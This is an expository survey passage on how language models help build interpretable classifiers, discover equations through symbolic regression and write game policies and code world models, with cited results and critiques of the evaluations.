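A concept bottleneck model makes every prediction pass through a layer of concepts that people can name. LLMs can now propose the concepts as well as detect them. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial LLM, for both jobs:

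1. Haiku sees the class names and some labelled examples, and writes ten yes-or-no features.
2. It reads each training example and returns ten ones and zeros.
3. A logistic regression learns a weight for each feature, and cross-validation measures its accuracy.
4. The program works out how much accuracy drops without each feature, how often each feature applies in each class, and which classes the model confuses.
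5. Haiku keeps the strongest features and replaces the weak ones. The new set survives only if cross-validated accuracy rises. Return to step 2.

Ten rounds with 500 examples take about 5,000 LLM calls. After that, each new input needs one call, the same as asking the LLM for the label directly.

One of the three test tasks was to predict who would default on a loan secured by their home. The data came as a table of credit-report figures, which the researchers turned into text. This is the full set of features for that task:

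| Feature | Size of weight |
|---|---|
| Revolving debt burden above 40 | 0.652 |
| Fewer than 15 satisfactory trades | 0.539 |
| Last illegal trade 0 to 12 months ago | 0.505 |
| Less than 90% of trades legal | 0.399 |
| First trade under 100 months ago, and at least 3 trades opened in the last year | 0.374 |
| At least 2 banks with a high ratio | 0.314 |
| At least 1 trade insolvent for over 60 days | 0.285 |
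| At least 3 inquiries in 6 months, and at most 25 trades in total | 0.131 |
| At most 5 trades in total, and at least 2 opened in the last year | 0.088 |
| Installment debt burden above 85 | 0.050 |

A "trade" is a credit account, and an "illegal" one is presumably an account whose holder missed payments. The published weights have no signs, so they don't show which class each feature favours. If the first and seventh features both favour "at risk", having both adds 0.94 to the model's sum and multiplies the odds of that label by about 2.6. A loan officer could look up the figure behind either feature in the credit report and dispute it.

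The next table shows the percentage of test cases each method got right. The word-count baseline is a logistic regression on the words in each text, with rarer words weighted more heavily.

| Task | Word counts | First ten features | Evolved features | Haiku asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic (4 classes) | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| Emotion in a comment (7 classes) | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
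| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

Each figure is an average over three test splits of about 100 cases. A single split that size has a standard error of almost five points, so the evolved features' lead over word counts on credit risk could be partly luck. Their 18-point lead over direct prompting is too large to be explained by luck.

When prompted directly to predict credit risk, Haiku labelled 81% of the people in the test set "at risk", although only half were. It correctly identified 80% to 84% of the risky applicants but only 14% to 26% of the others. Haiku was mostly giving one answer, but someone who saw only its overall accuracy of 50.7% might conclude that the task was hard. The evolved features did about equally well on both classes.

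Counting Haiku's direct answers in each class is enough to expose this failure, although Butler and colleagues credit the readable features with exposing it. The comparison is also uneven, because the logistic regression learned from about 400 labelled applicants, while Haiku had none to learn from when asked directly.

More importantly, this example doesn't need an LLM once the features exist. All ten are thresholds on columns of the original table, so a line of Python could apply each one. Haiku had to evaluate them only because the researchers had turned the table into text. An ordinary logistic regression on the columns would have been a more demanding baseline than word counts, in which the number 40 is just another word. It is also hard to tell how much the repeated rounds contributed, because two of the ten features survive from the first draft according to the paper's text, but seven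 do according to its chart.

### Finding the questions

Butler and colleagues' method starts from class names and a task description, whereas earlier systems looked for questions by comparing two piles of text. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) showed GPT-3 five texts from each pile and had it complete a sentence about how the second pile differed from the first. Their system, D3, repeated this with different samples until it had 60 descriptions, such as "is military-related". For each description, a second network looked at 400 random pairs, one text from each pile, and chose the text that fitted the description better. The description's score was the share of pairs in which the network chose the text from the second pile.

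The researchers tested the system on 54 classification datasets, counting a success when one of its top five descriptions was close to a human-written one. Adding the checker raised the success rate of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 7% to 31%. Fine-tuning raised it to 61%, and a larger GPT-3 raised it to 76%. The descriptions also exposed a flaw in a public collection of spam texts. Models trained on it always treated hyperlinks as a sign of spam.

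Two piles can differ in ways nobody cares about. D5, the successor system that Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, therefore adds the user's goal to the prompt, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. It scores a description *h* by how much more often it holds in pile A than in pile B:

*V*(*h*) = average of *T*(*h*, *x*) over A − average of *T*(*h*, *x*) over B

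*T*(*h*, *x*) is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that description *h* is true of text *x*. During the search, a language model estimates this value instead of people. When the researchers planted known differences in artificial texts, GPT-4's best description matched the planted difference 27% of the time. This fell to 15% without the goal and to 8% without the check.

Other methods start from labels and look for hypotheses that predict them. HypoGeniC (2024) has an LLM propose hypotheses from a few labelled examples, then tests them on more. It raises the scores of hypotheses that predict well and collects the examples that the top-scoring ones get wrong, which the LLM later uses to write new hypotheses. HypotheSAEs (2025) runs a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts and picks out the features that predict the label. An LLM then compares texts where each feature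 is strong with texts where it is absent, and names the feature. With this method, the search can cover the whole dataset instead of only the few texts that fit in a prompt, but a name may describe its feature badly, so it needs to be tested separately.

D5's output can be useful without running any model afterward. For example, an airline manager may only want to learn that complaints about legroom are more common at a low-cost subsidiary. The yes-or-no judgements are opaque, but that becomes a lasting problem only when someone deploys the questions as a classifier.

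### Trees of questions

In *ACT*, Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) introduced the Agentic Classification Tree, a decision tree that classifies text by asking a question at each split. Each split starts with a deliberately uninformative question: "Does this example belong to the positive class?" An LLM answers it for every training text. The program then shows the LLM which texts fell on the wrong side, and the LLM describes what sets them apart and uses that description to rewrite the question. After 10 or 20 rewrites, the program keeps the question that left the two sides least mixed.

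Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is, and equals one minus the sum of the squared class shares. A group split evenly between two classes scores 0.5, and a group with a single class scores 0. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have tuberculosis, and only 20 patients, all with tuberculosis, cough up blood. Splitting on that symptom gives a "yes" group that scores 0 and a "no" group, with 30 cases among 80 patients, that scores 0.47. The average of the two scores, weighted by group size, is 0.375.

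In a published run to separate tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis, the empty question scored 0.495, barely better than no split. The first rewrite asked about severe symptoms such as coughing up blood, weight loss or high fever, and scored 0.470. The second asked only about coughing up blood and scored 0.468.

The table shows each method's accuracy in percent. For the published tree method, it uses the more accurate of two settings. Figures for methods that use an LLM are averages over four small models. "Concept tags" is a simple concept bottleneck. An LLM picks out concepts and marks each text for them, and an ordinary tree learner uses the marks. RuleFit learns if-then rules over word counts.

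| Task | LLM asked directly | Concept tags | RuleFit | Tree of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 62.3 | 64.7 | 80.2 | 72.8 |
| Spam | 89.4 | 73.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 84.5 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| Bank customers leaving | 49.8 | 55.8 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Film reviews | 94.1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 95.1 |

Word-count rules beat the questions on two of the five tasks, although the questions won on all five with GPT-4.1 Mini, the best of the four models. Grari and colleagues object that RuleFit's rules are hard to interpret, and a condition like "nasal ≤ 0.238" supports their objection. But a computer can apply that condition the same way every time, without a language model.

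The film reviews show that a tree can be readable while most of the judgement stays hidden inside the LLM. The tree scored 20 points higher than rules about words but only one point higher than the LLM did when asked directly for the sentiment, most likely because the tree's questions draw on the LLM's own judgement of whether a review is favourable. On bank customers, direct prompting did no better than chance, as on credit risk, so the tree's questions about bank customers must have added something learned from the data.

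A related method puts a short list of rules at each node instead of one question. In *Large Language Models Are Interpretable Learners* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025), an LLM writes rules that assign each text a label. The texts given each label then go to a further node, whose rules correct the mistakes. On a made-up task where the label depends on a hidden combination of three symbols, the method reached 96.8% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the best method that put everything into one prompt. On written descriptions of similar bird species, its accuracy was between 61% and 80%.

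### Do models and people answer alike?

Wang and colleagues accept that nobody can interpret how the LLM turns raw input into concepts, but point out that human perception is no easier to explain. Still, a reader who approves the rule "the beak is hooked" approves it as people understand it, and the LLM may apply it differently. D3 counts a description as true of a text when most crowdworkers agree that it is, so we can test whether the LLM applies a rule as people do.

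Wang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that models differ in how they apply the same rules. GPT-4 wrote a program for the symbol task, and three models applied it. GPT-4 got 99.5% of the labels right, GPT-3.5 got 74.5%, and an early Gemini model got 57.7%. GPT-4 and Gemini must have disagreed on at least 41.8% of the inputs, even though the rules contain only precise conditions such as "x1 = A1". All three models are now old, and current ones would probably follow such rules far more reliably.

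Vaguer rules are harder to assess. When the same three models applied GPT-4's rules for telling two species of waterthrush apart, their accuracy ranged only from 63% to 68%. They may still have given different answers, because two models that are each right 65% of the time can disagree on as many as 70% of cases.

Agreement with people was moderate for D5. The researchers compared the model's scores for 13 descriptions with scores from crowdworkers, and the rank correlation was 0.71. They had picked candidates that seemed likely to hold up, so this may flatter the system. For the five descriptions that they discuss in detail, the model's score was always higher:

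| Description | Crowdworkers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Refers to illegal immigrants as criminals | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Has an informal tone | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Mentions children or family | 0.08 | 0.11 |

Different readings of the rule may not explain the whole gap. The model scored the same texts that had suggested the descriptions, while the crowdworkers scored new ones. Any difference found by searching one set of texts tends to shrink on new texts.

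People aren't a perfect standard either. Zhong and colleagues had to warn D5's crowdworkers that "Really love the flight!!" doesn't mention a good breakfast, even though the two seem related. An LLM that answers ten questions in one call could make the same mistake, basing answers that look separate on its overall impression. Some questions need an expert, such as whether a report of drug use mentions psychedelics. Checking is also expensive, and crowdworkers' judgements on 21 descriptions cost about $1,500.

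Wang and colleagues also gave people the rules and had them label pictures of video-game creatures. The people got 90.4% right, compared with 95.7% for the model, though on one set of creatures they scored 70% and the model 90%. So the rules contain most of the needed information, but similar accuracy again doesn't show that the people and the model agreed on each picture.

Rewording a rule could also change the answers. Wang and colleagues paraphrased the instruction that tells the LLM to write rules, and accuracy changed by less than five points on the three tasks they tried. That is reassuring about how the rules are generated, but it doesn't show whether the same model would give the same answers to "the review mentions a refund" and "the customer asks for money back". Strictly, those two rules should sometimes get different answers, because a review can mention a refund that the customer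 never asked for.

Small error rates add up along a tree. If an LLM answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three questions on a path right only 86% of the time. Butler and colleagues warn that wrong answers can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and recommend measuring the accuracy of the answers separately from the accuracy of the predictions. The answers would be easy to check on their credit data, since the original columns contain the right ones.

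### Taking the language model out again

Some questions are already close to code. Butler and colleagues instructed Haiku to write features that it could check directly, without counting or subjective judgement. One feature for emotions was "contains anxiety/worry-related words: nervous, worried, anxious, scared, terrified". A regular expression can search for those five words, but Haiku may also have matched "dreading", so the two sets of results need to be compared on real comments. Another feature, the presence of a rhetorical question, has no obvious pattern to search for.

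For questions like that, a builder could use extraction, fitting a small word-count model for each question to the LLM's answers on several thousand unlabelled texts. Gao and colleagues trained a lightweight reader for J-Miner in much the same way. Each small model would have its own fidelity, so users could see which of the ten questions it still answered much as the LLM did and which had become crude keyword tests.

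ACT's results give a rough idea of how much accuracy this might lose, since ACT compares questions with rules about words. The word rules were more accurate on average on jailbreak prompts and two points less accurate on spam. On film reviews they were 20 points less accurate, which suggests that much of what the LLM contributes there could not be expressed as a list of words.

A less drastic option is to keep a network but stop it from changing. D5's validator is Flan-T5, an open model fine-tuned on crowdworkers' answers. An organisation can store its own copy of such a model so that no provider can change or withdraw it. It can also measure once how well the model agrees with people and expect the result to hold for similar texts, though the model's individual judgements remain as opaque as before.

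## Can language models find equations that fit data?

Ordinary language is useful for ideas that are hard to define exactly, like "the customer asks for a refund". A relation between measured quantities can be stated precisely as a formula, and anyone with a calculator can apply the formula without an LLM.

### Searching through formulas

A symbolic regression program stores each candidate formula as a tree. Operations sit where branches meet, and variables and constants sit at the tips. The pendulum formula 2π√(*L*/*g*) has six parts: a multiplication, the constant 2π, a square root, a division, *L* and *g*. The program scores each tree by its error and its length, for example with

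score = error + *λ* × (number of parts)

Lower scores are better, and *λ* is the extra error the user will accept to make the formula one part shorter.

PySR, a widely used tool that Miles Cranmer described in a 2023 paper, searches by evolution. It keeps a population of trees, changes some at random, swaps branches between others, and keeps those that score well. The search gets much harder as the number of variables grows. With two variables, there are 5,120 trees that have three operations, each of them +, −, × or ÷, and a variable at all four tips. There are 3.2 million with ten variables and about 1.5 trillion with 263, although some are the same formula written differently. When Saveliev, Holt and colleagues (2026) ran PySR on a genetics dataset with 263 variables in *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression*, it hadn't finished after three hours. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point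 out in *LLM-SRBench* that the random changes also take no account of what scientists already know.

### From a skeleton to an equation

An LLM can narrow the search because it has learned from textbooks which terms usually appear in which laws. In LLM-SR (2024), the LLM writes a skeleton, a short Python function that fixes the structure of an equation but leaves its constants open. An ordinary optimizer then fits the constants to the data. LLM-SR scores the result and prompts the LLM to improve on earlier attempts, much as in the loops that write classifiers.

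Suppose the task is to predict the acceleration of a weight on a spring from its position *x* and velocity *v*. The LLM might start with a damped oscillator, in which the spring pulls the weight back and friction slows it down:

```
def acceleration(x, v, p):
    return -p[0] * x - p[1] * v
```

The optimizer fits the constants to the first three measurements in this table and doesn't see the fourth.

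| *x* | *v* | Measured acceleration | First skeleton | Second skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −5 | −7.4 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | −16 | −14.8 | −16 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −39 | −22.2 | −39 |

Least squares gives constants of 7.4 and 0.5. The predicted pull is too strong at *x* = 1 and too weak at *x* = 2, so the LLM might add a third term, −*p*₂*x*³, for a spring that stiffens as it stretches. Refitting then gives *a* = −4*x* − 0.5*v* − *x*³. This equation fits the first three measurements exactly, but that is weak evidence, since three adjustable constants can usually fit any three measurements. Its correct prediction of the fourth measurement is much stronger evidence.

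Other systems use the LLM differently. LaSR (2024) keeps PySR's evolutionary search, but an LLM describes in words what the best formulas so far have in common, such as exponential decay, and these concepts guide later proposals. In Saveliev and colleagues' system, IGSR, the LLM proposes about five terms at a time and linear regression finds their weights. The program then sets each weight to zero in turn, measures how much the error on held-out data rises, and keeps the six terms that cause the largest increases. Going from 10 variables to 263 increased IGSR's running time by only about 25%.

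Newer systems run the loop as an agent. In *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one LLM proposes formulas, diagnoses missing terms, shortens formulas and checks for errors. The program chooses which of these four roles comes next based on what has recently gone wrong. For example, if many formulas fail to run, it favours checking and shortening over proposing new ones.

### Did the LLM already know the answer?

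Researchers had usually tested symbolic regression on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. An LLM told that the variables are a pendulum's length, gravity and period can write the formula without using the data. Shojaee and colleagues saw signs of this on the Feynman problems. An LLM's error dropped suddenly within the first few attempts, whereas a real search would usually improve more gradually.

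Their benchmark, LLM-SRBench, came out in April 2025 and contains 239 problems meant to prevent such recall. For 111 of them, the researchers solved a Feynman equation for a different variable, as one might turn *T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*) into *g* = 4π²*L*/*T*². They dropped any problem that an LLM could solve without data. The other 128 come from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science, and mix familiar terms with ones that GPT-4o made up. In an equation for the rate of a chemical reaction, for example, −*kA* is a familiar term and *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴) is a made-up one, where *A* is a concentration.

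The benchmark measures two kinds of accuracy. Symbolic accuracy is the share of problems where the formula has the same form as the true one, whatever the values of its constants. GPT-4o judged whether the forms matched and agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems. Numerical accuracy is the share of problems where the formula's predictions fall within a set percentage of the true values. The table gives both for GPT-4o mini at launch, in percent. The synthetic columns average the four subjects, weighted by number of problems.

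| Method | Rearranged laws: right form | Rearranged laws: within 10% | Synthetic: right form | Synthetic: within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without data | 7.2 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| LaSR | 6.3 | 50.5 | 11.2 | 39.6 |
| LLM-SR | 31.5 | 39.6 | 13.5 | 49.8 |

LaSR predicted well on half of the rearranged laws but found the right form for only one in 16. On the synthetic problems, the best score over all four subjects was 13.5%. The 28.1% that Shojaee and colleagues report as the best result is LaSR's score in materials science alone.

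*LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recall more directly. The researchers prompted Qwen3-32B, an open LLM, for equations over 100 rounds, each time showing it the best equation so far and that equation's error. The model reproduced 31 of 120 Feynman equations exactly. It also reproduced 17 of 63 well-known systems of differential equations, but only 2 after the researchers replaced the variable names with labels like *x*₀.

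The 31 equations don't prove that the LLM was only recalling them, because it could use the errors to improve its guesses. The fall from 17 to 2 when the names were hidden is better evidence that it relied on recognising the problem, although hiding the names also removes legitimate knowledge, as it did with CLIPPER. So high scores on textbook laws, such as those that *SymbolicLM* (2026) reports for an LLM trained to do symbolic regression, don't show how well a system would find a new law.

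### Can a fixed list of terms do as well?

Yao, Yin and colleagues (July 2026) argued in *Library Reachability in LSR-Synth* that many of the benchmark's synthetic problems have equations that are new but contain only familiar terms. They replaced the LLM with a program that picks terms from a fixed list, which doesn't depend on what the variables mean. For a problem with two variables, the list has 30 terms, including powers, sines, exponentials, logarithms and a few products. The program tries each term, refits all the constants, and keeps the term that reduces the error most. It repeats this up to five times.

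The table gives results, in percent, on 129 synthetic problems. The first three rows show the best published figures for earlier systems, including SR-Scientist, an LLM agent that proposes equations and tests them itself.

| Method | Within 1% | Right form |
|---|---|---|
| PySR | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| LLM-SR | 41.1 | 5.4 |
| SR-Scientist | 63.6 | 7.8 |
| Fixed list | 77.7 | 19.8 |
| LLM's terms | 49.8 | 8.1 |
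| LLM's terms, with variable names hidden | 41.1 | 2.7 |
| Fixed list and LLM's terms | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Powers and products only | 27.5 | 1.6 |
| Powers and products, and LLM's terms | 58.1 | 10.1 |

The fixed list had the highest symbolic accuracy even though Yao and colleagues used a stricter test than the earlier work. An LLM compared each formula with the true one ten times, and they counted a formula as correct only if the LLM approved it every time. The comparison with the first three systems is still only approximate because the methods had different budgets. LLM-SR's 5.4% is also lower than its 13.5% at launch, probably because the LLM and the judging differed.

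The lower rows are a fairer test because they use the same data and search procedure. Adding the LLM's terms to the full list made almost no difference. At the 1% tolerance, the LLM's terms succeeded in 257 of 516 runs, and the fixed list also succeeded in 254 of those. But when the list was cut down to powers and products, adding the LLM's terms more than doubled numerical accuracy. The LLM also did better when it was given the variable names. This suggests it had useful knowledge, but on this benchmark a short list of common mathematical functions already covered most of what it could add.

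Numerical fit has kept improving. With a small LLM of 8 billion parameters, A-SR came within 1% on 48.3% of the synthetic problems, averaged over the four subjects, compared with 25.8% for the best earlier method, though part of A-SR's figure comes from the data used to fit its equations. *L2G-SR* (2026) reports a better fit than A-SR on every part of the benchmark. In *RISR* (2026), a version that left the formula search to the LLM alone came within 1% on only 7.75% of problems, so the numerical methods used with the LLM matter a great deal. Most of these tests use small or old LLMs, and stronger ones may do better.

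### Where the LLM has helped

An LLM seems to help most when an equation has to hold beyond the range of the data used to fit it. The next table compares errors inside and outside that range, using figures that Zhao and colleagues collected. An error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average. LLM-SR used GPT-3.5.

| Task | PySR, inside | PySR, outside | LLM-SR, inside | LLM-SR, outside |
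|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damped oscillator | 0.0009 | 0.311 | 0.0000005 | 0.0005 |
| Bacterial growth | 0.038 | 1.01 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Stretched aluminium | 0.033 | 0.130 | 0.021 | 0.052 |

PySR's equation for bacterial growth fitted the training data well but was useless outside their range. LLM-SR's advantage was smaller on the aluminium data, the only real measurements. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that newer LLMs, including GPT-5, beat PySR on simulated dynamical systems, especially outside the training range.

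Better data can help more than an LLM does. In LLM-ACES, the LLM only chooses which operations PySR may use. PySR fits several candidate equations, and LLM-ACES then takes new measurements from a starting point where the candidates' predictions disagree most. On 63 systems of differential equations with the names hidden, PySR found the right form for 18.7% of the equations from fixed data. Using a standard statistical method to choose new measurements, without an LLM, raised that to 62.3%, and LLM-ACES reached 70.8%.

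The spring example shows why the choice of data matters. If the weight never moves more than 0.1 from rest, the spring's pull causes an acceleration of up to about 0.4, and the cubic term changes that by only 0.001, so both skeletons would fit almost equally well. At a distance of 3, they would predict accelerations of about −12 and −39, so one measurement there would show which is right.

### What a found equation tells a scientist

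A scientist can see which variables an equation uses and what happens when one of them grows. She can also check its units, since only quantities of the same kind can be added. These checks matter in an example from *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026). The true formula for a moving object's mass is *m*₀/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *m*₀ is its mass at rest, *v* its speed and *c* the speed of light. LLM-SR returned *m*₀/√|1 − *m*₀²|, which fitted the data almost perfectly, presumably because *m*₀ and *v*/*c* had the same values in that dataset.

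The units look wrong because the formula subtracts a squared mass from a plain number. Giving the fitted constant in front of *m*₀² its own units would fix this, so a unit check isn't decisive when an optimizer can add constants freely. But a physicist would still reject the formula immediately because it leaves out speed.

Errors can be harder to spot when the wrong terms look reasonable. Saveliev and colleagues ran IGSR 25 times on simulated tumours whose equations they knew. Twelve runs recovered six of the seven true terms. The other 13 replaced part of the growth law, *x* log *x*, with a mixture of √*x* and log *x* that gave a similar curve. A doctor who used one of those 13 equations could predict the tumour's size fairly well and still be wrong about how it grows. No run found the seventh term, a small effect of radiotherapy.

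The same researchers also tested a hypothesis drawn from an equation in a laboratory experiment. RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, pauses at many points along the DNA. In IGSR's equation for the strength of these pauses, DNA methylation, a chemical tag on the DNA, had a negative effect overall, which suggested that methylation within genes reduces pausing. When the team treated human colon cancer cells with a drug that removes methylation, pauses became more frequent and stronger in both repeats of the experiment.

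This result is good evidence that a readable equation can suggest a worthwhile experiment. It supports only the direction of one effect in one type of cell, and the drug may have changed the cells in other ways. The team that built IGSR also ran the test, so it doesn't yet show outside experts adopting the equation. Saveliev and colleagues describe the equation as an approximation that generates hypotheses, not an exact mechanism.

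Psychologists face a similar problem with CogFunSearch, a 2025 system in which an LLM writes short programs that predict behaviour. According to *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), researchers judge such programs mainly by how well they fit the data. The paper adds two checks that human modellers normally make: whether the data can determine each parameter's value, and whether the program's steps make causal sense.

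The clearest case of experts learning from an LLM-written program comes from mathematics, and the program didn't have to fit any data. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how the FunSearch team looked for large cap sets, which are collections of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three in a line. The researchers read the programs FunSearch had produced and noticed symmetries they hadn't known about. They then restricted the search to solutions with those symmetries, which soon led to the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on the size of the biggest cap sets.

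## How do language models write policies and simulators for agents?

Symbolic regression finds equations that describe how something behaves, but an agent also has to decide what to do. An LLM can write two kinds of program for that. A programmatic policy takes the current situation and returns an action. A code world model takes a situation and a possible action and returns what would happen next. To choose an action with a world model, the agent also needs a planner, a separate program that tries out actions in the model and picks the best.

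Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A policy for this game fits in three lines:

```
def choose(stones):
    remainder = stones % 4        # what is left over after dividing by 4
    return remainder if remainder > 0 else 1
```

A world model contains the rules instead:

```
def legal_moves(stones):     return [n for n in (1, 2, 3) if n <= stones]
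def next_state(stones, n):   return stones - n
def last_mover_won(stones):  return stones == 0
```

Anyone can read the policy, work out its move for any pile, and confirm that the move is always legal. Seeing why the moves are good is harder. With nine stones, for example, the policy takes one and leaves eight. Whatever the opponent then takes, the policy can reduce the pile to four and then to zero, but the code does not include this reasoning.

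The world model is easy to check against the rules of the game, but it isn't enough to predict the agent's move, which also depends on the planner. A planner that searches only two moves ahead can't reach the end of the game from nine stones, so it has no basis for choosing one move over another.

The two programs also need different edits when the rules change. If taking the last stone now loses the game, someone has to change one function in the world model, and the planner will play the new game, whereas the policy needs a new strategy.

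### Code that plays by itself

VIPER gets a policy by copying a trained network. Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoHarness*, had an LLM write policies without a network to copy. The team, from Google DeepMind, started with a smaller problem, which is that LLMs often break the rules of games. In a chess competition on the Kaggle website, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small Google model. The researchers had the same model write two Python functions for each game, one to propose a move and one to check whether a move is legal. The procedure is:

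1. Play the game with the current code in ten parallel copies, for up to 1,000 moves. Stop when the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. Collect up to five of the failures and summarise the errors.
3. Show the LLM the code and the errors, and prompt it for a better version. If the checker approved an illegal move, the LLM rewrites both functions. If the checker correctly rejected the move, it rewrites only the function that proposed it.
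4. Keep all the versions, choose one to improve next, and return to step 1.

Step 4 uses Thompson sampling, which usually picks versions with a high share of legal moves but sometimes tries less promising ones. The search ends when every move is legal or time runs out.

Lou and colleagues ran this on 145 text games, including chess, sudoku and blackjack. They removed the lists of available moves that some of the games normally print. On a subset of 32 games, the search took 14.5 rounds on average, though chess took 64. In new tests, the finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games.

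The checkers are still imperfect. When Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the moves and the code only checked them, illegal moves occurred in 7 of 16 one-player games, at rates between 0.1% and 3.4%. One likely reason is that the LLM tries moves that the code's own proposals never included, so the search never tested the checker on them. The search also doesn't penalise a checker for rejecting legal moves, so a chess checker that never allowed castling could still get a perfect score. This would matter more if someone used such a checker to screen an agent's actions outside games.

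The checkers still helped a lot in two-player games. With a checker, Gemini-2.5-Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38.2%, and it came out ahead in 9 of 16 games. It also won 64.8% of its matches against a copy of itself without a checker. The LLM chose every move in these matches, so they don't show that code alone can play well against an opponent. Lou and colleagues didn't try to write full policies for two-player games, because good play often requires searching through the opponent's possible replies, which would also require a world model.

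For 16 one-player games, they had the LLM write the whole policy. They changed the score that guides the search to 0 if the code makes an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5*r* otherwise, where *r* is the game's reward, from 0 to 1. The search took 89.4 rounds on average. The table shows average rewards for five of the games and for all 16. GPT-5.2-High is OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its reasoning effort set to high.

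| Game | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-5.2-High | Code policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 0.682 | 0.429 | 1.000 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.103 | 0.183 | 0.597 |
| 2048 | 0.378 | 0.745 | 0.912 |
| Minesweeper | 0.586 | 1.000 | 0.940 |
| Bandit | 0.201 | 1.000 | 0.459 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.707 | 0.844 | 0.870 |

The code policies beat GPT-5.2-High on three games, lost on five and tied on eight. Their higher average comes from large wins on three puzzles, and GPT-5.2-High played each game only five times, so it is fairer to call the two about equal. But the code made no illegal moves and cost almost nothing to run, while testing GPT-5.2 at its two settings cost about $640. The code also played much better than the small model that wrote it, which averaged 0.673.

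A reader of the Minesweeper policy's code can see how it chooses squares and what it assumes about the board. In Minesweeper, each number gives the count of mines in the neighbouring squares. The policy first looks for squares that must be safe. For example, if there is exactly one mine among squares A and B, and exactly one among A, B and C, then C is safe. If no square is certain to be safe, the policy estimates the risk of each and picks the lowest. For squares that touch no number, the estimate assumes that the board has ten mines, which a comment in the code describes as the usual number for an eight-by-eight board. A reader can spot that assumption and correct it before using the policy on a larger board.

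### Structure and constants

An LLM can also write code that controls a machine. *Code as Policies* did this for robots in 2023, and AlphaEvolve later applied evolutionary search to whole codebases. A search like AutoHarness's can improve a controller by running it in simulation and showing the LLM the controller's failures.

Controllers depend more on exact numbers than puzzle programs do. A simple one for balancing a pole on a cart might be:

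```
push = k1 * angle + k2 * angular_speed
```

An LLM can easily suggest this form, but the best values of *k*₁ and *k*₂ depend on the weight of the cart and the length of the pole. If the LLM has to guess them, a good form may score badly and the search may discard it. A numerical optimizer can set the constants instead, as LLM-SR does for equations. Unlike with equations, there is no table of correct pushes to fit, so the optimizer has to try different values in simulation and keep those that balance the pole longest. The result is still one readable line, although a reader can't tell whether 31.7 is better than 28.4 without running the policy.

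### Code that contains the rules

WorldCoder, a 2024 system, has an LLM write a Python model of its surroundings as it explores them. When an observation contradicts the model, the LLM rewrites the code. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) notes that WorldCoder needs someone to supply an object-based description of the scene. GIF-MCTS, also from 2024, works from previously recorded experience and uses a tree search to generate and repair candidate programs.

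PoE-World (2025) combines many small programs, called experts, to handle events that involve chance. PoE stands for "product of experts", because the method multiplies the experts' predictions. If one expert gives a ball a 60% chance of going left and another gives it 90%, the products are 0.54 for left and 0.04 for right. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives a 93% chance of left.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, extended the approach to games with opponents and hidden cards. Gemini 2.5 Pro sees the rules in ordinary language and records of five games played at random. It then writes functions that:

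- list the legal moves
- update the state of the game after a move
- give the probabilities of chance events, such as dealing a card
- determine what each player can see
- award the points and detect the end of the game

Every move in the recorded games becomes a test, which the code passes if it predicts what happened. The LLM gets the error messages from failed tests and revises the code until the code passes every test or the budget runs out.

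The LLM can also write a value function, which estimates how good a position is so that the planner doesn't have to play every line of play to the end. The researchers had no correct values to test this function against, so they generated several functions and held a tournament to pick the best.

During play, a standard planner called Monte Carlo tree search runs 1,000 simulations before each move without calling the LLM. It simulates moves more often if they have done well so far.

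### Guessing the hidden cards

A planner can't simulate a card game without a hand for the opponent. Lehrach and colleagues therefore have the LLM write another function that guesses the full history of the game, including the deal, from what one player has seen. The world model replays that history, and the guess is possible if the player would see the same cards and bets in the replay as she did in the game.

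The test accepts guesses that are possible but unlikely. For example, an opponent who raises the bet probably has a good card, but a function that deals him any unseen card would pass. The planner may then underestimate how often he has a good card.

In the easier version of the task, the recorded games reveal every hidden card afterwards, so the tests can check the state of the game directly. In the harder version, the recordings never reveal the hidden cards, so the tests can check only that the guessed history reproduces what the player saw and that the code runs without errors. On new games of Bargaining, in which two players negotiate over items, the share of guesses that passed fell from 100% in the easier version to 67% in the harder one.

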